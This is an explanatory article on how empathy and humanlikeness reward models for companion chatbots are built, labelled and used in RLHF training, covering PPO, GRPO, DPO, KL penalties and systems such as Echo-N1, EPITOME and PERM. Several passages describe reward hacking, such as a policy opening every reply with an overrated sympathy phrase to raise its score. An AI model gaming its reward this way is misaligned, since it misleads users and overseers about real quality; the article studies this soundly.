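# Empathy and humanlikeness reward models for chatbots: how they are built, what they measure and how training exploits them

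## Reward models and the training loop they steer

People talk to companion chatbots much as they would to a friend, a confidant or a fictional character. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training on web text teaches the network little more than how to continue a passage, so developers train it further to hold a conversation. One method they use is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually represents overall helpfulness for a general assistant, but for some companion chatbots it represents something narrower, such as how empathetic a reply is or how much it sounds like a person. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained a companion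 model on the sum of an empathy score and a humanlikeness score.

The *policy* is the chatbot being trained, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given conversation. The *reward model* scores those replies.

### Why warmth has no answer key

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how developers train models for mathematics and coding directly against automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. There is no equivalent check for whether a reply is comforting. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to run through the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress before giving nearly the same advice, which is to do one practice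 run and let themselves rest. Most people would probably call the second reply more empathetic, but no fact settles the matter, and some users would prefer the first.

People who can't write down a rule for warmth can usually still pick the warmer of two replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. OpenAI established the standard recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model against the reward model's scores. These scores approximate the choices labellers made in a controlled setting, which are themselves a proxy for what users will want later. The underlying problem, according to Lambert, is that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots.

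### One training step

In the example of the user with the presentation, the training program feeds the conversation so far to the policy, which writes several replies, say four. The replies differ because the policy draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The reward model reads the conversation with each reply and scores the replies 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. An algorithm turns each score into an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse the reply did than expected. It then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, making the tokens of better-than-expected replies more probable and those of worse-than-expected replies less probable. The program does this for a batch of conversations at once and repeats the cycle over many batches. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied such a loop to mathematics, with the policy writing 64 answers to every question and receiving one update per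 round.

In this loop, the policy receives only a number, not a correction or a model answer. The update reinforces whatever earned the first reply its 2.0, whether that was understanding the user's fear or opening with a stock phrase of sympathy that the reward model happens to overrate.

### Learning a score from preference pairs

The raw material for most reward models is the *preference pair*: two replies to the same conversation, one labelled better than the other. To get from such labels to a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the chance that a person prefers A is

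P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%.

Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to people's choices. The model scores both replies in a pair, and the loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability those scores give to the reply people chose. If the model scores the chosen reply 2.0 and the other 1.0, the loss is 0.31. If it reverses those scores, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to its weights is larger.

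The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the conversation leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2.0 in a conversation about exam nerves and a score of 2.0 in one about a bereavement therefore need not mean equally good replies.

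The formula also assumes that each reply has a single underlying strength, which people's choices measure with some noise. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' strengths is about 1. If the raters split evenly, the best-fitting gap is zero, whether they could not tell the replies apart or half found A intrusive and half found B cold. Losing that distinction is tolerable when replies differ in accuracy, but it is more of a problem for empathy, where the disagreement may be the most important information in the data.

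### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Developers can use different algorithms to update the policy from reward scores. Early RLHF work on chatbots relied on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses an extra network, the value model, to predict a reply's reward. If the value model predicts 1.2 and the reply scores 2.0, the advantage, which is the difference between the two, is roughly +0.8. In practice, the value model makes a new prediction at every token, so different parts of a reply can receive different credit.

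PPO also limits how far a single round of training can move the policy, because repeated updates on one batch can otherwise wreck it. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) divide the new probability of each choice by its old probability and remove any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the reply and its advantage is positive, the algorithm stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the algorithm stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 0.08.

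*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the limit and drops the value model. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The four scores above have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in a high-scoring reply becomes more likely along with the rest. Subtracting the group mean suits a Bradley-Terry score because it cancels any arbitrary amount the reward model adds to all replies in one conversation.

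The division is a bigger problem. If the four scores had been 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, the advantages would have been the same, even though a gap of 0.02 under the Bradley-Terry formula means only a 50.5% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, which is almost a coin toss. GRPO can therefore push as hard on a difference that is mostly noise as on a real one. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to groups whose rewards barely vary.

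Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues score a reply as β × log(p / p₀), where p is the probability the policy now gives the reply, p₀ is the probability it gave at the start, and β is a constant the developer sets. They put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy itself on the preference pairs. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the other produces a score gap of only 0.14. This corresponds to a 53% predicted preference, so training still pushes strongly to widen the gap. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the policy's scores rank the pair in the wrong order.

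DPO is much simpler to run than PPO or GRPO, but in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the policy's new replies are never scored. The policy is therefore less likely to find a scorer's flaws, but it also gets no feedback on new habits it develops during training.

### The KL penalty

The limit inside PPO and GRPO applies to one round at a time, and many small permitted moves can add up to a long journey. To hold the policy near its starting point over a whole run, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. The training goal becomes

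average reward − β × KL(current policy, starting policy).

The penalty for a single reply is β × log(p / p₀), where p is the reply's probability under the current policy and p₀ is its probability under the starting policy. If the policy is now 20 times as likely to write a reply as it was at the start, the logarithm is 3.0, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and a reward of 2.0 falls to 1.7. PPO recipes usually subtract the penalty from the reward like this, whereas *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the loss as a separate term.

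Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing text similar to what the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only on such text. It also keeps replies varied. Without it, the policy might settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

How much the KL penalty restrains training depends heavily on β. The policy that best satisfies the combined goal multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two replies were equally likely at the start and now score 2.0 and 1.0. With β at 1, the ideal policy produces the first 2.7 times as often as the second. With β at 0.1, it produces the first about 22,000 times as often. A real training run may not reach the ideal policy, but it moves toward it.

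The penalty measures only distance from the starting policy, so it does little to stop a policy from exploiting reward model errors that it can reach with a small change. For example, if the starting policy opens one reply in ten with "That sounds really hard", a policy that opens every reply that way, and is otherwise unchanged, is at a distance of log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the average reward by only 0.23. If the reward model overrates the phrase by half a point, the gain from using it in every reply is larger than the penalty.

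Many developers of reasoning models now switch off the KL penalty, according to Lambert. This is easier to defend when an automatic check supplies the reward, because a correct sum stays correct however oddly the policy writes. A learned score for warmth may become inaccurate as the policy's writing changes.

### Scalar models, prompted judges and generative reward models

The training loop needs a number for each reply, which can come from any source. A *scalar reward model* outputs it directly. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal summary of the conversation and reply into a single number, and train the whole model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Scoring a reply takes one quick pass through the network, which matters when a training run needs a great many scores. But the scores don't show why one reply got 2.0 and another 0.5.

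A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that is given written instructions but no training for the task. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt, which tells the model to compare two answers, explain its comparison briefly, ignore the answers' length and order, and then pick one or declare a tie. Such judges were first used to evaluate chatbots and soon after to train them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces this step to AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that used a judge's verdicts in place of human feedback. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to empathy. Their judge scores replies on five-point scales with detailed criteria, and they use GRPO to train the policy on the combined scores.

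Prompted judges draw on broad knowledge and need no labelled data. But *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) and *RightDiff* (2026) both describe them as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured procedure. Detailed criteria like those in *PERM* partly supply one. An outside company that owns the judge can also change it without notice, and a carefully tuned prompt may then stop working.

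A *generative reward model* also reasons in text before it gives a verdict, but developers train it specifically to judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this training moved from better prompts to fine-tuning on examples and DPO, and more recently to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Developers can use this last method even though empathy has no answer key, by rewarding the model whenever its verdict matches a preference label.

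The verdict has to be converted into a number before training can use it. Some systems extract a score from the written judgement. *GRAM* (2025) instead has the model predict a label for the better of two replies and uses the predicted probability, which lies between 0 and 1, as the score. Other systems record only a pass or a fail. If every reply in a group passes, they all get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from that conversation.

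*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model, and Lambert covers both under one heading. Distinguishing them by training is still useful, because a developer can retrain a generative reward model on the bad replies that fooled it but can fix a prompted judge only by changing the prompt or the model. Sources disagree on whether written reasoning improves scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes generative models as more accurate than scalar ones, while Lambert finds that they tend to score lower on the standard tests of reward models.

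### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

*Over-optimisation* is training so far that the reward score keeps rising while the quality people would recognise in the replies levels off and then falls. In *reward hacking*, the policy earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the score instead of producing the quality the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable once people or an algorithm optimise hard for it.

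## What empathy labels capture and who supplies them

A score can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure even before training begins, because every preference pair for empathy depends on what the labeller takes empathy to be and what the labeller can know. Research teams differ widely on both.

### Competing definitions

Psychologists often divide empathy into three facets. Emotional (or affective) empathy means resonating with another person's emotion, cognitive empathy means understanding their point of view, and motivational empathy is the concern that moves someone to help. Emotional and motivational empathy presuppose feelings that nobody can check for in a chatbot. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) therefore redefines the facets as behaviour a user can observe. Users judge whether the chatbot recognised their feelings for the emotional facet, and whether it recognised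 their perspective for the cognitive one. The motivational facet becomes five behaviours: fitting the response to the user's needs, expressing care, showing interest, taking the user's circumstances into account and remembering earlier conversations.

Zhang and colleagues use the same three facets in the prompt for Echo-N1's empathy judge, but for the motivational facet they emphasize care and acceptance, and warn against excessive guidance and steering users toward self-improvement. A reply that moves quickly to practical help could therefore show motivational empathy in the psychologists' sense but lose marks on that facet from Echo-N1's judge.

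*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) defines empathy so that raters can score it in short written replies on support forums. Raters using its scheme, EPITOME, score three mechanisms as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). An *emotional reaction* expresses warmth, compassion or concern. If someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack, "Everything will be fine" is a weak reaction and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. An *interpretation* conveys an understanding of what the person is going through, weakly in "I understand how you feel" and strongly in "This must be terrifying". An *exploration* asks about something the person has not said. "What happened?" is weak because it would fit any post, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

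A reply that only gives advice or information scores 0 on all three EPITOME mechanisms. Raters found a strong emotional reaction in only 6% of 10,143 forum replies and a strong interpretation in 26%. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later built a training reward from EPITOME. It counted emotional reactions as affective empathy and the other two mechanisms as cognitive empathy, which left no mechanism for motivational empathy.

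The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard treated empathy as a process between two people instead of a property of one person's words. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides this process into three phases. In *resonation*, the listener takes in the speaker's experience and it becomes vivid to them. In *expression*, the listener conveys that understanding. In *reception*, the speaker becomes aware of being understood. Each phase can happen without the next. A listener may understand and say nothing, or express the understanding well to someone who mishears it. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) adds that repeating someone's words back with a show of concern does not count as expression unless the listener has resonated with the speaker.

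On a strict reading, no label on a chatbot's text can show that the first phase, resonation, took place. As a proxy, Wang and colleagues have their policy write an analysis of the user's state before it replies, and a judge scores the analysis for resonation.

### One reply under each definition

Suppose a user writes that they are presenting to their whole department tomorrow and can't stop shaking. The chatbot answers, "That must be terrifying. Run through the slides once, then go to bed." Applying the definitions by hand gives something like this:

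| Definition | Component | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three facets | Cognitive | High | Names the fear behind the shaking |
| | Emotional | Low | Offers little warmth |
| | Motivational, as the urge to help | High | Gives a workable plan |
| | Motivational, as in Echo-N1's prompt | Low | Goes straight to instructions |
| EPITOME | Emotional reaction | 0 of 2 | Expresses no compassion or concern |
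| | Interpretation | 2 of 2 | States a specific inferred feeling |
| | Exploration | 0 of 2 | Asks nothing |
| Empathy Cycle | Resonation | Unknown | The text cannot show it |
| | Expression | Moderate | Conveys understanding, but briefly |
| | Reception | Unknown | Depends on the user |

The reply's EPITOME scores add up to 2 out of 6. A reply made of two of the strong examples above, "I feel really sad for you. Are you feeling alone right now?", would earn at least 4 without helping with the presentation. The advice alone would have scored 0, even if the user came for advice. Under the Empathy Cycle, the reply can't be judged until we know how the user received it. Someone worried about forgetting their lines may feel relieved, while someone who dreads a hostile manager in the front row may feel dismissed.

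These differences carry over into trained models. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) took 18 labelling tasks from nine datasets, trained a small language model on one task, and measured whether this helped or hurt it on another. The best predictors of the result were how finely a dataset's creators had defined empathy and how directly the labels matched that definition, ahead of the amount of data and the similarity of the texts. Tasks that labelled specific components of empathy helped more often and did harm less often. Some datasets lose this detail during labelling. The creators of one dataset of condolences started from a theory with six dimensions, but their raters had to combine all six into a single number. A reward model that learns one overall empathy score from preference pairs similarly reduces empathy to a single number.

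### What each kind of labeller can know

The most direct source of empathy labels is the person who received the reply. For SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues asked employees of a large technology company to bring real tasks and problems to one of four AI assistants over about four weeks. After each conversation, they rated every reply for empathy overall and on the seven dimensions, or marked empathy as irrelevant. The 109 people who completed the study supplied 695 conversations and considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies.

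Some of the participants' reasons did not appear in the conversation. One participant marked an assistant down for not offering videos and leadership talks, which they had never asked for. Another told the assistant that its seven productivity tips were overwhelming, and it apologised and offered three simpler ones. The participant called the empathy superficial and wrote that the same treatment from a person would have felt invalidating, though an outside reader might have given the assistant credit for apologising.

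Recipients know whether they felt understood, but they usually see only one reply and cannot tell how a different one would have felt. Their ratings can also be so generous that a model has few examples of failure to learn from. Of the 672 conversations that Suh and colleagues could release, 604 had an average rating that rounded to good or very good, and only 20 had one that rounded to poor or very poor.

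Outside readers can compare several replies side by side, but they have to guess at the user's state of mind. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such guesses are. They had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. They scored the labels by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the author's emotions that a reader found with the share of the reader's labels that were right. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32. Those who differed on at least two of the three scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40.

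The models did better because they found more of the emotions, 50% on average against 29% for the demographically similar readers. When either group named an emotion, it matched the author's label only 38% of the time. Recognising an emotion is a different task from judging a reply to it, but a labeller who misreads the emotion will find it harder to judge the reply.

A trained clinician has a better idea of what tends to help people over time, which may not be what feels best in the moment. One SENSE-7 participant wrote about the guilt of suing their sister, and the assistant replied that it could not help and suggested a mental health professional. A clinician might approve of the referral. The participant also accepted it, but objected that the assistant had responded to a cry for help by first refusing to help.

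Clinical training does not give raters access to the client's experience either. Barrett-Lennard reports that independent judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated weakly, and sometimes not at all, with how well clients felt understood. Therapists' ratings of their own empathy did little better. Still, *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis covering 6,138 clients, found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and how well therapy turned out. Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately therapists read their clients did.

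Eight crowdworkers supplied EPITOME's labels, using a scheme that Sharma and colleagues designed with clinical psychologists. The researchers trained the crowdworkers through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. They acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy the person in distress perceives, but they considered it difficult and ethically risky to ask people in distress for ratings.

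A language model can label thousands of replies cheaply and apply the same instructions to each, but its only evidence is the text. Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full SENSE-7 conversations and definitions of all seven dimensions, then asked it to predict users' average ratings. It picked the right level out of five 48.7% of the time, while always choosing the most common level would have been right about 47% of the time. Its predictions rose and fell somewhat with users' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match in order), but they were far too inaccurate to replace those ratings.

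### How the Echo-N1 team made its preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues combined a language model with human annotators. They started from a large set of human-annotated conversations and turned them into training pairs in six steps:

1. A language model discards irrelevant conversations and selects those in which the user needs empathy. A separate filter removes sexual content, which the selection step can confuse with emotional need.
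2. A second prompt asks a model to infer the user's profile and situation, then their preferences and sensitivities, and finally what a good reply to their last message would have to do. The team tried several models and settled on Gemini 2.5 Pro.
3. The same model writes five replies, grades them from 1 to 5 and explains each grade.
4. The person who originally annotated the conversation checks the results.
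5. The model rewrites the weaker replies, restructuring them, strengthening the companion's persona and polishing the language. It produces several 5-point replies in different styles and finally a single "golden" one.
6. The team pairs golden replies with lower-graded ones from step 3.

The team limited the model to rewriting replies graded 3 or lower after finding that over-editing often made replies graded 4 or 5 less coherent or less warm. Some of those replies dropped to a 3.

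The prompt for Echo-N1's trained judge defines a 1 as a harmful reply that takes the wrong direction and a 3 as a reply that takes the right direction but has clear flaws. It describes a 5 as almost impossible to achieve, yet the pipeline aims to produce one for every conversation. Gemini also writes the bad replies, so the reward model learns from Gemini's version of bad empathy, which may differ from the mistakes a policy makes during training. The better replies also tended to be longer, which caused trouble once the team trained a policy on the scores.

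### Whose taste ends up in the labels

Zhang and colleagues gave the model this much responsibility because they expected annotators to do the job badly. They argue that empathy has no universal standard, since a reply that feels natural to an expressive user may seem intrusive to an avoidant one. No annotator can fully take on another person's perspective, so annotators will drift toward rewarding what they would like to hear. Asking users does not solve the problem either, because people don't reliably know what they need. Someone who claims to prefer enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical ones under stress. The team therefore writes general principles of empathy and has a strong model infer each user's preferences from the conversation.

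The worry about annotators is reasonable, because Li and colleagues found that people read strangers' emotions poorly, but did better when the stranger resembled them. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people who judged answers on behalf of a particular user agreed on only 40% of the personalised prompts, although the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

One objection to asking users is that people may not predict accurately what they would want. This applies to questionnaires filled in beforehand, but it is weaker for SENSE-7, whose participants rated replies they had just received.

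A language model cannot take the user's perspective either, which is the larger difficulty. It works from the same conversation as the annotator, and GPT-4o's results on SENSE-7 suggest that the conversation leaves out a lot. Telling the model whose viewpoint to adopt may not fix this. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reports that giving a model a persona changed its judgments of search results without consistently bringing them closer to people's.

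So the pipeline replaces the annotators' biases with a model's, which may be harder to notice. Annotators' tastes differ, so with enough annotators some of the differences cancel out, and disagreement at least shows that a case is contested. A single model's taste biases every pair in the same direction. Agreement between models can also easily be mistaken for accuracy. Li and colleagues found that language models generally agreed with each other more than human readers did, even though most of the emotions the models named did not match the authors' labels.

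The written principles reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them. Echo-N1's warning against guidance may suit many people who talk to a companion chatbot, but one SENSE-7 participant particularly liked an assistant that acknowledged their anxiety and then moved on to practical advice. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the SENSE-7 ratings, has a similar problem. Users wanted much more empathy when in distress than when learning a skill, but two of the researchers then designed the target style for each group of tasks themselves.

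The pipeline's main safeguard is verification by the original annotator, which would be more useful if that annotator had played the user in the conversation. Their check would then be close to a recipient's own label, whereas an outside reader would have the same bias that led the team to use a model.

Annotators who review a model's grades see them before forming their own view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of review with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels shifted. They also felt more confident, though they worked no faster. Language models appeared more accurate when evaluated against these labels than against labels people had produced unaided.

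The check also covers only the replies from step 3, so it misses the golden replies, which come from later rewriting and are the preferred side of every pair. A more informative test would have the person who played the user rank the golden reply among the others without seeing any grades.

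## Reward models that score the empathy of a single reply

To use empathy labels in training, a team has to turn them into a numerical score. The first systems scored each reply with small classifiers. Later systems have a language model reason about the user before it scores the reply, which takes longer but lets the score depend on what that user seems to need.

### Classifiers as rewards

The early systems used EPITOME, which rates a reply's emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration as absent, weak or strong. PARTNER, a 2021 system from the same researchers, computed its reward with classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a small language model. A reply earned more reward when the classifiers rated it as more empathetic.

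EmpRL, the system Ma and colleagues built in 2024, rewards a match instead of a maximum. It has one classifier for each EPITOME mechanism. Each classifier takes in a conversation and a reply, and outputs a probability for each of the three levels. On forum replies held back from training, the classifiers chose the right level 88% of the time for emotional reactions, 85% for interpretations and 95% for explorations. During training, EmpRL compares the policy's reply with the reply a person gave in the same conversation:

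reward = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + L₃)).

Each L is the negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the policy's reply having the same level as the person's, so the reward is the product of the three probabilities. Suppose the person's reply had a weak emotional reaction, no interpretation and strong exploration. If the classifiers give the policy's reply probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 for those levels, the reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Ma and colleagues subtract a KL penalty and train the policy with PPO.

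Matching discourages the policy from showing more sympathy than a person would, but it also rewards the policy for being cold when the person's reply was cold. The three levels leave out most of what a reply contains, so a specific question about the wrong subject may score as well as one about the right subject. The classifiers were also trained on mental health forums, while the policy was trained on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about everyday emotional situations, which the accuracy figures above do not cover.

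Wang and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on PARTNER's reward as a baseline for *PERM*. They tested it on EQ-Bench3, in which a language model scores responses to difficult social situations. Warmth rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20 and humanlikeness from 10.2 to 10.7, but depth of insight barely changed and the overall score fell from 60.1 to 59.7 out of 100.

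### Scores learned from ratings and contrasts

A scalar reward model can learn from users' own ratings instead of fixed categories. SENSE-7 supplied only 672 rated conversations, so Shayegani and colleagues added contrasting versions by having GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's side of each conversation twice, once in an empathetic style suited to the task and once in an unempathetic style. Their model scores a whole conversation from 0 to 1. The model is mostly an existing reward model with frozen weights, and training adjusts only a small network on top.

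The loss has three terms:

(s − r)² − log[exp(βR₊) / (exp(βR₊) + exp(βr) + exp(βR₋))] − log[exp(βr) / (exp(βr) + exp(βR₋))].

Here s is the model's score for the original conversation, r is the user's rating of it, and R₊ and R₋ are the model's scores for the empathetic and unempathetic rewrites. The first term pulls the score toward the user's rating. The other two are Bradley-Terry terms that train the model to score the empathetic rewrite above the original and the original above the unempathetic rewrite.

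The constant β determines how far apart training pushes the scores. Suppose r is 0.6, R₊ is 0.8 and R₋ is 0.3. With β at 10, the formula gives the empathetic rewrite an 88% chance of being the best of the three, so training has little left to correct. With β at 1, the chance is only 41%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Shayegani and colleagues found that a smaller β separated good conversations from bad ones more clearly in a related preference model.

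The weak point is that the terms train the model toward different things, because the ratings come from users while the rewrites follow the researchers' own target styles. When the team trained one model on ratings alone, its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with users' ratings and explained less than a fifth of their variation.

Shayegani and colleagues used these models only to evaluate chatbots. They trained the chatbots by imitation, fitting small sets of extra weights called adapters to the empathetic style of rewrite. In conversations about distressing, social or personal situations, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter chatbot's score from 0.27 to 0.87. The reward model had learned to score that style highly, so the rise mostly shows that the adapters picked it up. The team left reinforcement learning to future work, so the score has not been tested on a chatbot trained to raise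 it.

*EchoChat* (2026) extends learned scores to speech. Its reward model rates the empathy of a spoken reply's content from 0 to 5 and gives the voice a 1 if it fits the user's emotional state or a 0 if it doesn't. The system divides the content score by 5 and combines it with the voice score, so a reply with kind words in the wrong tone gets a lower reward.

*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer long posts on Chinese counselling sites. Its reward model converts the post and the answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). Each post comes with a professional counsellor's answer as the good example. The bad examples are answers with a mismatched emotion, stock sentences that appear often in the data, and answers to other posts. Training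 uses a triplet loss:

loss = max(0, cos(post, bad) − cos(post, good) + m),

where m is the margin by which the good answer should win. With m at 0.2, similarities of 0.7 for the good answer and 0.6 for the bad one give a loss of 0.1. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone.

In reinforcement learning, an answer earns 1 point if its similarity to the post passes a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. The policy earns another point for writing a correctly formatted four-part analysis before the answer, covering the user's emotions, their causes, the user's intentions and a strategy. A simple text search checks for the four parts, but nothing checks whether they are correct.

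The loss only compares answers to the same post, so the threshold does not fit well with it. Suppose the good and bad answers to one post have similarities of 0.9 and 0.65, and those to another have 0.6 and 0.3. Both pairs satisfy the margin, but a threshold of 0.62 passes the bad answer to the first post and fails the good answer to the second.

Human readers still ranked Empathy-R1's answers first most often. Twenty members of the public compared anonymised answers from six models on 100 sampled posts, and Empathy-R1's came first 44.3% of the time, against 16.3% for the runner-up, the untrained base model. On posts from an older dataset the lead was smaller, at 37.5% against 28.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The rankings reflect all of Empathy-R1's training, which also included fine-tuning on 200 human answers with reasoning that a psychology professional had reviewed. Yao and colleagues did not test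 a version without the answer reward, so that reward's share of the improvement is unknown.

### Judging the reasoning and the reply together

A policy can pass a format check with a poor analysis, or write a good analysis and then ignore it in its reply. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a support chatbot to work through three steps before it replies. The chatbot analyses the conversation so far, infers the user's emotional state (also using a photo of their face, if there is one) and picks a support strategy. If separate reward models scored the steps and the reply, one might give a high score to an analysis that calls for comfort while the other gave a high score to a reply full of practical advice. PEER instead uses one generative reward model, UnifiReward, to score the three steps and then the reply in sequence, so the reply's score takes the steps into account.

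Twenty trained annotators marked each reasoning step true or false and compared pairs of replies. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for the steps and 0.56 for the replies. The team calculated these figures after discarding reply comparisons on which no two annotators agreed, so the raw agreement on replies was probably lower.

The reward adds up as follows:

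- 0.5 for each step that UnifiReward marks true, up to 1.5
- 0.5 if the reply matches or beats a reference reply from the dataset
- 1 if the output contains all the required parts

The reply therefore accounts for only 0.5 of the 3 points. An output with three true steps and a losing reply earns 2.5, while one with three false steps and a winning reply earns 1.5. Once the policy has learned the format, every output gets the format point and GRPO cancels it out, but the steps still outweigh the reply by three to one. Training therefore strongly favors analyses that UnifiReward will accept. Because the steps also influence the verdict on the reply, a persuasive analysis may help a mediocre reply win.

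Joint judging seems to reduce contradictions between the verdicts on steps and replies. With an earlier version of the system, Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o check 1,000 outputs and found far fewer mismatches than with two separate models. Training took 12.5% longer per round. Policies trained on the joint reward averaged 79.7 on ESC-Eval, a test of emotional support, compared with 77.7 for separate rewards. That gain is small, and language models did all the scoring.

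### PERM's three judges and a bystander

PERM also scores both an analysis and a reply, but with prompts instead of a trained reward model. The policy gets a user's message along with a short persona and a description of the situation. It writes an analysis of the user's state and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores them from 1 to 5 under three prompts, which follow the phases of Barrett-Lennard's Empathy Cycle:

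- *Resonation* applies to the analysis. Naming the right emotion without explaining it earns a 2. A 5 requires linking the event to the user's identity, values or deepest needs.
- *Expression* applies to the reply's wording. Polite customer service earns a 2, the natural tone of an acquaintance a 3, and something worthy of a great novel a 5.
- *Reception* has the judge imagine being the user. An intrusive reply earns a 1, one that brings relief a 3, and one that meets an unspoken need a 4. For a 5, the user must feel moved and eager to keep talking.

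The published expression prompt has a slot for the analysis where the reply should go. This is probably a copying error, since the paper's formula applies the score to the reply.

After rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues combine them with a harmonic mean:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception).

Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.6, but their harmonic mean is 3 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 5) = 0.4. The harmonic mean also gives more reward for improving the lowest score. Raising the 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the reward from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas raising one of the 0.8s to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.41. With an ordinary average, either change would add about 0.07. A policy whose replies are well written but don't move the user therefore gains little from improving the writing further.

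All three scores reward empathy, so a policy might still neglect everything else. A fourth prompt, the *bystander*, marks the reply out of 100 for usefulness, clarity, efficiency, neutrality and accuracy, with instructions to give no credit for emotional expressiveness alone. This score acts only as a penalty:

total reward = empathy reward − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score).

If the bystander gives the reply in the example 70 out of 100, the penalty is 0.15 and the total falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A separate penalty applies to replies longer than 768 tokens.

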